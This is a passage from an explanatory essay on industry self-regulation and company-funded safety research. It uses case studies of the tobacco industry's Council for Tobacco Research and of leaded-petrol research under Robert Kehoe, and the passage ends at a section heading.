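# Self-regulation and industry-funded safety research: what other high-stakes industries show

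## What self-regulation and company-funded safety research are

Industry self-regulation means that companies write their own rules on safety or conduct and apply those rules to themselves, either alone or through a joint body such as a trade association. Industry-funded safety research is research that companies pay for into the dangers of products they sell, whether their own staff or outside scientists carry it out. Cigarette makers, drug companies, chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities, airlines and developers of artificial intelligence have all used one or both. Some did so before any government regulated them, some did so hoping to avoid regulation, and many still do so alongside a regulator.

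Self-regulation and company-funded safety research belong together because both give a company the same conflict of interest. Its staff often know more than anyone else about a danger the company may be creating, but the company stands to lose money if they report or fix it. According to *The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (Social Science Space, 2019), industry was paying for two-thirds of medical research worldwide by 2011.

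### The forms they take

Lawyers mostly use the term "self-regulation" for groups. In *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on law and economics, Ogus (1997) explains that the "self" is normally a set of companies or professionals who constrain one another. Ogus sorts these arrangements by their distance from government and their legal force. They range from standards that members may ignore without penalty to rules that a minister has approved and a court will enforce.

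A single company's policy is the loosest form of self-regulation because the company can rewrite it. Exxon, for instance, introduced an 11-point safety management system in 1992, three years after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The example comes from the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

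A trade association's code binds many companies at once; the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied example. In the Australian Treasury's *Types of self-regulation in consumer markets in Australia*, a government taskforce found that codes were by far the most common form of self-regulation in the country, ranging from general statements of principle to lists of specific guaranteed practices. An association usually has other work that can conflict with writing standards. The American Petroleum Institute, for example, writes drilling standards and is also the oil industry's principal lobbyist. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's safety proposals had drifted from best practice towards the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost any operator could already meet. Because the US Interior Department had been adopting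 the institute's standards as federal regulations, those regulations were weakened too.

A joint inspection body goes further than a code because it sends people from outside a company to inspect and grade its plants. American nuclear utilities run one. When such a body both makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision, it is usually called a self-regulatory organisation. In delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees check that a design meets the official rules, as the US aviation regulator does with Boeing's engineers.

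Companies fund safety research in-house or through grants to outsiders. In-house scientists have access to data that nobody else has, and the company's managers control which findings are released. Grants attach a university's name to the research and give it some independence from the company, though how much depends on the contract.

### Why companies do it

One reason is that companies in a dangerous industry share a reputation. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too (Lenox, 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*). Outsiders can rarely tell a careful company from a careless one, so they blame all of them. A careful company therefore has a reason to work on its rivals' safety as well as its own.

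Companies also self-regulate to avert laws, which Lenox considers the most obvious pressure, and the tactic seems to work. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which gives an association a reason to welcome even its worst performers. The experiments measured support for regulation, not whether laws were passed, but the history of American coal ash is consistent with them. Electric utilities opposed regulation of the toxic residue from their power stations and offered a voluntary "Action Plan" instead, and the US Environmental Protection Agency backed off. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released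 more than a billion gallons of ash.

Expertise is a more respectable motive for self-regulation. Few people understand a reactor or a deepwater well, and governments often cannot match the salaries that industry pays them. Ogus adds that an industry body can gather information and amend its rules more cheaply than a ministry can, and that the industry, not the taxpayer, normally pays. The drawback is capture, which is when a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. Lobbyists need years to capture a public agency, but under self-regulation capture is "there from the outset", a phrase Ogus takes from the economist John Kay.

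A company that follows its industry's common code can also defend itself against liability by telling a court that it took reasonable care, even if its own record is poor. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe membership as a form of insurance against future mishaps.

Companies fund research for some of the same reasons they regulate themselves, and for two others. Regulators often require companies to study their own products before selling them. Sometimes a company also needs accurate results for its own decisions. For example, an oil company that funds geological research to decide where to drill gains nothing from overly optimistic findings.

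### How it can fail

Economists name three ways in which a voluntary scheme comes apart.

Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. A small solvent maker that spends nothing on safety still gains when its larger rivals' spending restores public trust in chemicals.

Adverse selection means that a self-regulation scheme attracts companies with poor safety records. A company whose plant leaks has more to gain from the good reputation that membership brings than a company whose plant doesn't, so it joins to shield itself from criticism.

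Moral hazard means taking less care when someone else bears part of the risk and nobody is watching. For example, a company in a self-regulation program that knows it won't be inspected can cut its maintenance budget and still keep the program's badge.

A problem close to moral hazard arose in American finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US markets, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. After Bear Stearns and others misjudged how a fall in house prices would affect them, the SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

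The obvious remedy is a sanction, a penalty that the scheme imposes on a member that breaks the rules, such as expulsion, a higher insurance premium or a report to the regulator. Lenox points out that associations have little room to impose sanctions. Competition law stops companies from acting together against a rival, a member that dislikes its punishment can resign, and free riders that never joined can't be sanctioned at all. Schemes survive anyway because a few large companies gain so much from the industry's good name that they will contribute more than their share and tolerate both lagging members and free riders.

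King and Lenox describe the view, held mainly by sociologists, that formal sanctions are unnecessary because informal pressures can be enough. A chief executive is embarrassed when their company ranks last in a closed meeting of peers, managers absorb new ideas of what is normal, and engineers share methods that save money as well as reducing harm. These effects are plausible, but they depend on somebody knowing which companies are behind, and a common code can hide this. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" because once every company has signed the same code, customers and campaigners lose differences they might have used to tell good performers from bad.

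### Symbolic adoption

The idea that an organisation might adopt safety measures for show has a well-known source in sociology, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They asked why so many organisations have the same departments, programmes and procedures when researchers kept finding that people ignored them in their daily work. They concluded that organisations gain legitimacy from having them. Courts, professions, insurers and the public expect a proper organisation to have certain parts, and one that has them gains support and resources whether or not they improve its work. In one of their examples, a company needs safety departments and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement".

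These expected parts often interfere with the work. Enforcing every formal rule would expose how badly the rules fit the work, so managers loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep goals vague, leave decisions to professionals whom nobody supervises closely, stop collecting figures on results, and make inspection a formality. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because closer scrutiny would be disruptive for them too.

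King and Lenox apply the argument to industry codes. Symbolic adoption here means formally joining a scheme without making the effort it requires. A company may do this out of deceit or naivety, and the two look the same from outside.

Using the theory to accuse companies of fraud goes further than Meyer and Rowan did. They write that the confidence such ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves to the façade often work hard behind it to make things run. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly. A safety department that exists for appearances may still employ able people who find real hazards.

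The theory also suggests that ceremony is more likely where results are hard to inspect. Buyers can inspect a car, so a carmaker has to build one that runs. A school's effect on its pupils is harder to inspect, so schools rely more on certificates. Safety from catastrophe is also hard to inspect. Serious accidents are rare, as King and Lenox note in explaining their choice of data, so they are weak evidence of how well any one company is doing, since a plant can go decades without an explosion through either good management or luck.

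### Three rival claims

The harshest claim is that self-regulation and company-funded safety research are institutional theatre, meaning that they look like safety work but change little in what companies make or do. On this view, companies still make genuine discoveries sometimes, as a by-product of hiring competent scientists for display. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who has written on corporate science, gave an example at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government. He said fossil fuel companies' internal papers showed an accurate understanding of climate change while the companies paid groups to tell the public that too little was known. A subtler variety is distraction research, in which a company funds sound work on other causes of a harm to draw attention away from its product. The claim would be hard to defend if companies had often acted on their own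 bad news, at real expense, before anyone forced them to.

A milder claim is that the research is real but biased. Sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do, a pattern researchers call the funding effect. Part of it may be publication bias, which arises when welcome results are published more often than unwelcome ones. But *Experimentation by industrial selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a formal model and cases from the history of medicine to show how a field can become biased even if every scientist in it is honest and publishes everything. Scientists use different methods, some of which happen to give results that suit a company. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods, which lets them do more work and win more recognition, and the field's conclusions move towards the company's. Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding on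 its own can make this worse, presumably because a funder that rewards past success will back the scientists whom the company has already made successful.

The size of the bias must vary a great deal. Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, had crowdsourced readers judge the abstracts of papers on foods with a healthy reputation, and found industry-funded work only 4.1% more positive than other work on the same topic. Companies have little to hide about foods such as grains, so it would be rash to assume the same figure for cigarettes.

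The most favourable claim about self-regulation is that it is sound under certain conditions. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, argue that it can be effective and efficient in at least some contexts. The Deepwater Horizon commission reached a similar view, but said self-regulation must supplement government oversight and never replace it. The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009 offshore oil workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. It attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation.

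The reliability of company-funded research may depend on whether the company needs the truth. Holman (2021), in *What, Me Worry?*, observes that the incentive to distort is strongest where science might restrict a profitable product and much weaker where, as in oil exploration, an error costs the company money. Holman was trying to explain why scholars of research policy mostly approve of industry's partnerships with universities while philosophers of science mostly disapprove. The policy scholars judge these partnerships by counts of papers and journal rankings, which cannot show whether a finding is true, and the philosophers tend to start from known scandals. Bravo and Elliott, in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, conclude that commercial interests can make research either more or less reliable, and discuss firewalls between funder and scientist as one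 remedy.

### Five questions to ask of each industry

An industry's public statements seldom include the details that determine whether its safety work is for show, biased or sound. Five questions bring out most of these details.

1. Who chose the research questions? A funder that picks the topics can keep a dangerous one off the list, and no later check on the quality of the studies will reveal the gap. The same goes for rules, where the choice of what to cover matters as much as the wording.

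2. Who could withhold the results? The answer is often in a contract. Social Science Space describes an early-career academic who found that an agreement her supervisor had signed barred her from publishing. The habit of secrecy spreads beyond formal bans: studies that Holman reviews found scientists with industry funding twice as likely as others to refuse requests for data or methods.

3. Could outsiders check? Since 1987 American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to a public register, so anyone can compare a chemical company's promises with its releases. Most industries have nothing like it.

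4. What happened to a company that failed? A rule that permits expulsion means little if the association has never expelled anyone. Timing matters too, since Ogus cites studies of advertising and commodity exchanges in which industry bodies began to enforce their rules firmly only when a government threatened to step in.

5. Did products or conduct change? This is the hardest to answer, because companies may improve for other reasons, such as a new law or cheaper equipment. A before-and-after figure is weak evidence unless there are similar companies outside the scheme to compare. Counts of training sessions, audits or published papers are weaker still: they record effort, much as a hospital might count the patients it treats and not the ones it cures.

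## Tobacco: the Council for Tobacco Research, 1954 to 1998

American cigarette companies jointly funded health research for more than forty years. Lawsuits and leaks later exposed what their executives and lawyers had written to one another about it, leaving a fuller record than exists for almost any other industry. Outsiders can use that record to compare what the companies wanted from the research with what they told the public.

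### Founding the council

In 1953 the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder and two colleagues reported that many mice had developed tumours after the team painted tar from cigarette smoke onto their backs. The experiment made it harder to argue that some other trait of smokers was to blame for lung cancer, a possibility that earlier studies had left open because they compared the smoking habits of people with and without the disease.

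Late that year the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response and hired Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review, the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that they would do better to support science than shun it. Funding research would amplify the scientists who doubted the link with disease. American sugar producers had run their own research body since the 1940s.

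On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate with public health officials and to set up a research body to investigate "all phases of tobacco use and health". A panel of experts "disinterested in the cigarette industry" was to judge the research proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994).

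Hill & Knowlton's staff described the aim differently in private. In a 1954 memo quoted in Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996), they wrote that the companies wanted a "pro-cigarettes" campaign and that its underlying purpose should be "reassurance of the public". They wrote that people needed to know of "weighty scientific views which hold there is no proof" that smoking causes lung cancer. The firm then ran the research body for its first few years.

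The companies also agreed that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's, according to the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009). Nobody would claim that a filter or a longer butt made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". The agreement broke down because filters and low tar sold too well. But it shows how a joint body can weaken safety work as well as pool it, since a company that can't advertise a safer product has little reason to pay to develop one.

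Some executives may have been sincere at the start. One of the industry's lawyers later recalled that in 1953 many officials expected the cancer claims to turn out false. In 1955 Clarence Cook Little, the research body's scientific director, told a television interviewer that if anyone found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the news "would be made public immediately".

### What the scientific board paid for

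The companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. Five of them funded it in proportion to their revenues. Most of the money went out as ordinary grants. Scientists proposed projects, a scientific advisory board of prominent researchers chose among them, and the council encouraged grantees to publish. *Science* reported that between 1954 and 1994 the council gave more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers, including $19.5 million in 1994 alone. When the American Medical Association asked medical schools about tobacco money in 1992, 52 of the 95 that replied had received some.

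Much of this research was excellent. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize and directed the National Institutes of Health, used a council grant in the mid-1980s to study oncogenes, genes that can help turn a cell cancerous. Other grantees studied how cells switch genes on and off, the receptors through which cells pick up signals, and the molecular workings of the immune system. All of this work helps explain how cancer arises, but little of it could show whether cigarettes cause it.

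The choice of people partly explains the gap between the founders' promise to investigate a danger and the research the committee funded. The companies selected the original board, and nobody on it was known to favour the view that cigarettes cause disease. Little, the committee's director, testified in a 1960 trial that it had funded no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved smoke to be carcinogenic. That reasoning is circular, since testing smoke is how researchers would find out whether it is carcinogenic. Little also dismissed animal experiments as relevant only to animals, and at that time the committee sponsored no epidemiology, the study of disease across populations. He had thus ruled out the three usual ways of investigating the danger.

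Later boards had less need of such rules, because a panel of molecular biologists asked to pick the best basic science will mostly pick molecular biology, and can do so in good faith. This resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner modelled, in which a funder shifts a field by choosing which honest scientists to fund. The council's grants probably influenced which questions scientists studied more than what answers they reached.

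The board did sometimes fund research that could hurt its sponsors. In 1977 Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, learned that the council was paying scientists to inject mice with smoke condensate to try to produce tumours. According to a memo that the Los Angeles Times obtained, Pepples was "somewhat jarred" and called these "red light" tests. He wrote that they would be a "serious burden" to the industry if they came out in court or in Congress. The board evidently had enough freedom to approve the project without asking its sponsors. Judging by the memo, at least some company lawyers regarded a direct test of the product as a threat.

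A year later Pepples explained why the board's freedom was useful to the companies. A cigarette maker needs to know the state of the science, he said, but it "cannot afford the risk of having in-house work turn sour". An unwelcome result from a company's own laboratory could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit", while a result produced under an undirected grant belonged to the outside scientist who received it. The independence that grantees took as a sign of good faith therefore also protected the companies legally.

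### What the grantees believed

In 1989, Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues surveyed council grantees about the dangers of smoking, which the industry claimed were an open question. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards of cigarette smoking* (1991) reports that the vast majority said smoking is an addiction that causes a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93 per cent "strongly" believed that smoking causes most lung cancer deaths. Only about one in six said that their own research had anything to do with the relationship between smoking and health.

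Cummings worked at a cancer institute, and grantees who doubted the dangers may have been less willing to answer its questionnaire. But a great many doubters would have to have not replied for there to be a real controversy despite the 93 per cent figure. The industry replied that it sponsored studies without regard to their results. The survey is consistent with that, because the council clearly hadn't required grantees to hold the companies' view. But the companies hadn't adopted the view of the experts they chose to fund, either. James Glenn, the council's president, told Congress in 1994 that nobody had been able to show that smoking "per se, causes any diseases".

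The council handled an unwelcome result in the same way. Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist at the Kaiser Permanente health system in California, used council money for a study that found higher rates of heart disease in smokers than in nonsmokers. He published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979, and he has not described any attempt by the council to stop him. However, the council took the unusual step of issuing a press release, in which it said that the study had not made "any suggestion of cause and effect" and that smoking may or may not be hazardous.

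Stanton Glantz, a cardiologist at the University of California and a leading critic of the industry, cited the episode as proof that the council would "trash" scientists whose results it disliked. Friedman thought that went too far, but told Science that the release was inappropriate from a supposedly unbiased funder and that he would have difficulty taking the council's money again. The release was technically right, since a difference in disease rates does not by itself prove a cause. But the council treated each study in isolation, even though many other studies had similar findings by 1979 and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer.

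### "Innocence by association"

Grantees and board members vigorously defended the council when Science interviewed them in 1996. Manfred Karnovsky, a retired Harvard biochemist, said that undue pressure had never come up in his ten years on the board. Peter Vogt, a virologist, compared the board favourably with the National Institutes of Health's review panels. Inder Verma of the Salk Institute said he had applied because he respected the people who would judge his application. Raymond Erikson of Harvard said that many board members felt they were helping young investigators when federal grants were scarce. Michael Guerin, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked why the industry should not pay for research on its products "rather than the taxpayer".

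Philip Morris promised the biologist Sydney Brenner's new institute in California $15 million a year for 15 years, the largest single grant that tobacco companies had ever given. Brenner had emphysema, which he thought tobacco had almost certainly caused, but he saw no objection to the money as long as he could do pure science with it.

Nothing in the record contradicts what these scientists said about their own grants. Kenneth Warner, a health economist at the University of Michigan, objected to how the companies used the scientists' involvement. He told Science that the industry wanted "innocence by association" and got it by pointing out that it was paying prominent researchers to investigate the causes of cancer. He thought the scientists did not realize how they were lending their names.

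The way the companies used the grants is good evidence for Warner's view. In 1990 the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds wrote to the principal of a New York school whose ten- and eleven-year-old pupils had sent the company letters about the dangers of smoking. The company cited the council as its "sincere attempt" to find out whether smoking was harmful, and added that scientists still did not know what caused the diseases reported to be associated with smoking. Glenn named prize-winning grantees and famous hospitals in his testimony to Congress. Industry lawyers did the same in court when smokers' families sued, and this led Massachusetts General Hospital to investigate. Its committee concluded in 1994 that the council had exploited scientists' reputations "without interfering directly" with their research, and the hospital barred its staff from taking the council's money.

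Two journals of the American Thoracic Society, an organization of lung specialists, went further and in December 1995 stopped considering any paper that the tobacco industry had funded. The *British Medical Journal* attacked the ban, arguing that systematically suppressing some studies would bias reviews of the evidence. Such publication bias is a serious objection to the ban. The ban also would not have solved the problem Warner described, because the companies benefited mostly from giving the grants, whatever the papers said or wherever they appeared.

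### The lawyers' projects

Between 1966 and 1991, about $18 million bypassed the scientific board and went to 139 "special projects" that the companies and their lawyers selected. The council passed the money on and, in Glenn's words, "merely acted as the administrative agent". The sum was equal to about 7 per cent of what the council gave in ordinary grants over its first forty years, but these projects dealt far more directly with smoking.

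Two law firms that worked for the industry wrote to the companies' top lawyers asking them to approve grants for particular scientists. Pepples told his chairman in 1978 that the purpose was to find scientists and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits or in a legislative forum". The Los Angeles Times traced the case of Henry Rothschild, a researcher at Louisiana State University whose application the scientific board rejected in 1981. Industry lawyers then funded his work on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer as a special project, and he later testified for the industry before Congress.

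Some of the projects fit the definition of distraction research closely. Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote in 1972 that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He worried that doubt alone no longer persuaded people and proposed offering them two alternative explanations. One was that the same inborn trait might make a person both smoke and fall ill. The other was that the diseases have so many causes that nobody can blame cigarettes. At least some special projects went to researchers looking for other explanations of smokers' high rates of heart disease and lung cancer.

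These are legitimate scientific questions. Genes do affect who gets lung cancer, and epidemiologists have to rule out other causes before blaming cigarettes. The problem was who chose the questions and how the answers were used. Carl Seltzer, formerly of Harvard and a regular recipient, toured Australia in 1979 telling reporters that smoking does not cause heart disease, and one of the law firms told Pepples that the visit had been a great success. In 1980, opponents of a smoking-control measure in California circulated a paper that quoted several recipients on secondhand smoke without mentioning who had paid them.

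The recipients denied that anyone had influenced them. Rothschild said there was "no quid pro quo", and Seltzer said the council had also supported research against the companies' interests. Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist in Canada, received $5.8 million between 1968 and 1990, nearly a third of all the special-project money. Sterling published a paper arguing that the Surgeon General vastly overestimated deaths from smoking, but told Science that he had worked independently and had not known until recently that lawyers were involved. He argued that scientific work should be judged by where it was published. But a journal's peer reviewers don't see the projects that lawyers declined to fund, or the results that were never submitted.

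Secrecy was another reason for lawyers to manage sensitive research. In the United States a client can usually refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers. Cigarette companies used this privilege to withhold 1,500 documents in a case brought over a smoker's death. H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, examined some of them and concluded in 1992 that the companies had abused the privilege. He wrote that they gave ordinary grants for research "generally unrelated to the core health issues" and sent the directly relevant work through lawyers so that they could hide it if it showed a hazard. He also wrote that the industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation". Later that year an appeals court vacated his order and removed him from the case because such language had damaged the appearance of impartiality. Another judge later examined much the same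 practices after a full trial.

### What the companies' own laboratories found

The best evidence that the council was for show is what the companies already knew. In 1953, before the Frank Statement, Claude Teague, a Reynolds chemist, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking causes lung cancer.

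Company chemists also found several suspected carcinogens in smoke, a finding that Little had promised to make public immediately. Alan Rodgman of Reynolds wrote in 1956 that the company needed a way to remove the carcinogens. In 1962 he reported that much of his department's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or material that the company might patent.

Other in-house research was more advanced than any done outside the companies. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of the trial evidence, company scientists studied how nicotine acts on the body and how a cigarette's design changes the dose. By the late 1960s and early 1970s they also understood why low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to help. People who switch to these brands puff more often, inhale more deeply, cover the ventilation holes with their fingers or smoke more cigarettes to get the nicotine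 they crave, so they take in more tar than the packet suggests. For some time the companies understood this better than public health researchers or regulators did, and they went on selling the brands as a reassurance to worried smokers.

The companies' private research was reliable because they depended on it to keep customers smoking. It produced the most important discoveries about the product, while the research they advertised mostly concerned other subjects. Tobacco therefore doesn't quite fit the view that safety research done for show sometimes yields a real discovery by accident.

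### The verdict

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade bodies, including the council, under a civil provision of a law written to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury. The trial lasted nine months and included 84 witnesses in court and almost 14,000 exhibits.

Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that the companies had for decades run a scheme to defraud smokers. They had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they manipulated its delivery, that they marketed to young people and that secondhand smoke is harmful. They had also misrepresented light cigarettes as less dangerous and suppressed research to mislead the public and limit their liability in court. The evidence showed that the council had issued misleading press releases and funded special projects to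 produce favourable results and witnesses. A sister body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, had coordinated the companies' research on secondhand smoke while making it appear independent.

Kessler held that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous designs off the market. She also noted that Liggett had broken with the other manufacturers by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and by helping prosecutors against them. In 2009 the appeals court upheld most of the judgment but ordered that the council, which by then existed only to wind up its affairs, be dismissed from the case.

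### After the council

The companies had agreed to close the council before Kessler ruled. The council suspended its funding in early 1998, according to the Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper at a university that had done millions of dollars' worth of research for the council since 1956. Later that year the companies settled lawsuits with 46 US states. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, an analysis of tobacco companies at scientific events, recounts that the settlement dissolved the council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

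Kessler's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, forbids the companies from "reconstituting the form or function" of the three bodies. It also required them to keep internal documents on public websites and to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. Appeals delayed the corrections for years. Signs carrying them did not go up in shops until 2023, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the groups that joined the case.

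The order does not apply to every tobacco company. Japan Tobacco has funded the Smoking Research Foundation since 1986, and *An analysis of research grants allocated to researchers* (Shiga, Nakagawasai and colleagues, 2024) examined the foundation's 2018 grants.

The largest successor was the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International launched in 2017 with a pledge of about $80 million a year for twelve years. The company sells cigarettes outside the United States and has been separate from the American Philip Morris since 2008. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Unlike the council, the foundation never disputed that smoking kills. But Philip Morris International also sold heated-tobacco devices and stood to gain from research that favoured switching to them over giving up nicotine. The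 World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same.

Philip Morris International made a final payment of $122.5 million in 2023 and ended the agreement. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and says it no longer accepts money from tobacco companies.

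## Oil and car companies: research on leaded petrol and on climate

From the 1920s to the 1960s, the makers of leaded petrol paid for almost all American research on whether lead harmed the public. From the late 1970s, Exxon studied whether burning oil would warm the planet. Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, belonged to General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, the company that later became Exxon.

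The researchers who studied leaded petrol published their work, and for some forty years most of their field accepted a mistaken idea of how much lead was normal. Exxon's scientists, by contrast, mostly forecast warming correctly, but the company's executives told the public that nobody could.

### The Bayway deaths

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engines from "knocking", which made more powerful cars possible. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The companies called it Ethyl and left the word "lead" off the label. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, takes this as a sign that they were worried about its toxicity.

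*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes a letter of October 1922 in which a chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. A division head at the service opposed an investigation because it would take "perhaps a year", and recommended relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger. Thomas Midgley, one of the discoverers of the lead additive, replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

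General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes. The company and DuPont expected people to dismiss a private study, and this arrangement put a government agency's name on the results. In September 1923 the contract left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions, but by June 1924 it required the bureau to submit manuscripts to General Motors for comment. Two months later Ethyl Corporation asked for and got the right to approve them. The bureau also agreed to give newspapers no progress reports, and its staff avoided the word "lead" even in letters to one another. But in July 1924 General Motors' director of research told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger.

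In the last week of October 1924, five men died after working with the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Journalists soon learned of deaths at DuPont and General Motors plants. Needleman counts 13 to 15 known deaths in all, while Kovarik counts at least 17 in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*.

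The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary finding that leaded exhaust did not endanger the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the report inadequate. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said the experimental conditions were "fundamentally unsuited" to answering the real question. New York, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol.

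### Kehoe's rule

The Surgeon General called a national conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, said that a factory could control its own conditions, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum.

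Robert Kehoe made the argument that prevailed. He was a young physician at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate its plants. He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, the sale of leaded petrol "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a valuable product "on the basis of opinion".

The "show me the data" rule left the public to bear all the harm from delay, even though it sounds scientific. As Nriagu (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Ethyl would do well whichever way the facts turned out. It would have been right to sell lead if lead proved harmless, and could keep selling it for the decades it would take to prove harm. The company could also find some uncertainty in any study, especially if it controlled most of the data.

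Many people without a stake in Ethyl agreed with Kehoe. The president of the American Public Health Association said that nothing in the big cities' health statistics would justify a ban, and most public health officials wanted firm evidence of harm before supporting one. The critics had little evidence at that point, so it mattered who would collect it from then on.

The conference first gave the job to an expert committee paid from public funds. In seven months it examined 252 men. Some were drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, some did similar work with ordinary petrol, and the rest worked in two factories known for heavy lead dust. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if suitable regulations controlled its sale and use. But its members knew that the study was too short to detect a disease that developed slowly. They warned that longer exposure might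 cause such a disease and urged Congress to fund continued research.

Congress never funded further studies. Kehoe wrote that they should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", and the Public Health Service accepted this. Ethyl adopted the committee's safety measures in its factories, so self-regulation did change how the company treated workers, but drivers and pedestrians got no such protection. Sales resumed in 1926, and by 1985 Americans had burned more than six million tons of lead in their petrol.

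### "Normal" lead

Industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the university and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. He was also Ethyl's medical director. According to Needleman, nearly all the money for American lead research over the next fifty years came from industry, and most of it went to Kehoe. In a letter to the university's president, Kehoe called the laboratory "the only source of new information" on safety standards for lead. Kehoe studied his sponsors' product, whereas the tobacco council mostly paid for research on other subjects.

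Robert Kehoe's central claim was that everyone naturally has some lead in their body. He had found lead in workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the lead additive, and he treated them as an unexposed comparison group. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated these workers, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in people there too. He also found lead in the dishes they ate from, but he dismissed that finding.

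Kehoe added that the body could cope with this lead. In his experiments, volunteers usually came to excrete as much lead as they took in. He also argued that lead did no harm below a threshold. He put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and reported that young children did not get lead poisoning with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Ordinary Americans were well below both figures, so he saw "no reasonable basis for anxiety" about lead in the air.

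Some of Kehoe's measurements held up. Lead does occur naturally in soil, at an average of about 16 parts per million by an estimate he cited in his survey of the subject. The villagers and the Dayton workers did have lead in their bodies. However, his reagents, instruments and laboratory air also contained lead, which would have distorted the lowest readings most. His thresholds were useful mainly for recognising severe poisoning, because he defined the disease by symptoms a doctor could see. His worst mistake was to interpret the lead in people who were already exposed as the natural amount.

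A rival laboratory might have caught this within a few years, but Kehoe had no serious scientific challenger until the 1960s, when a researcher from another field disputed his work.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

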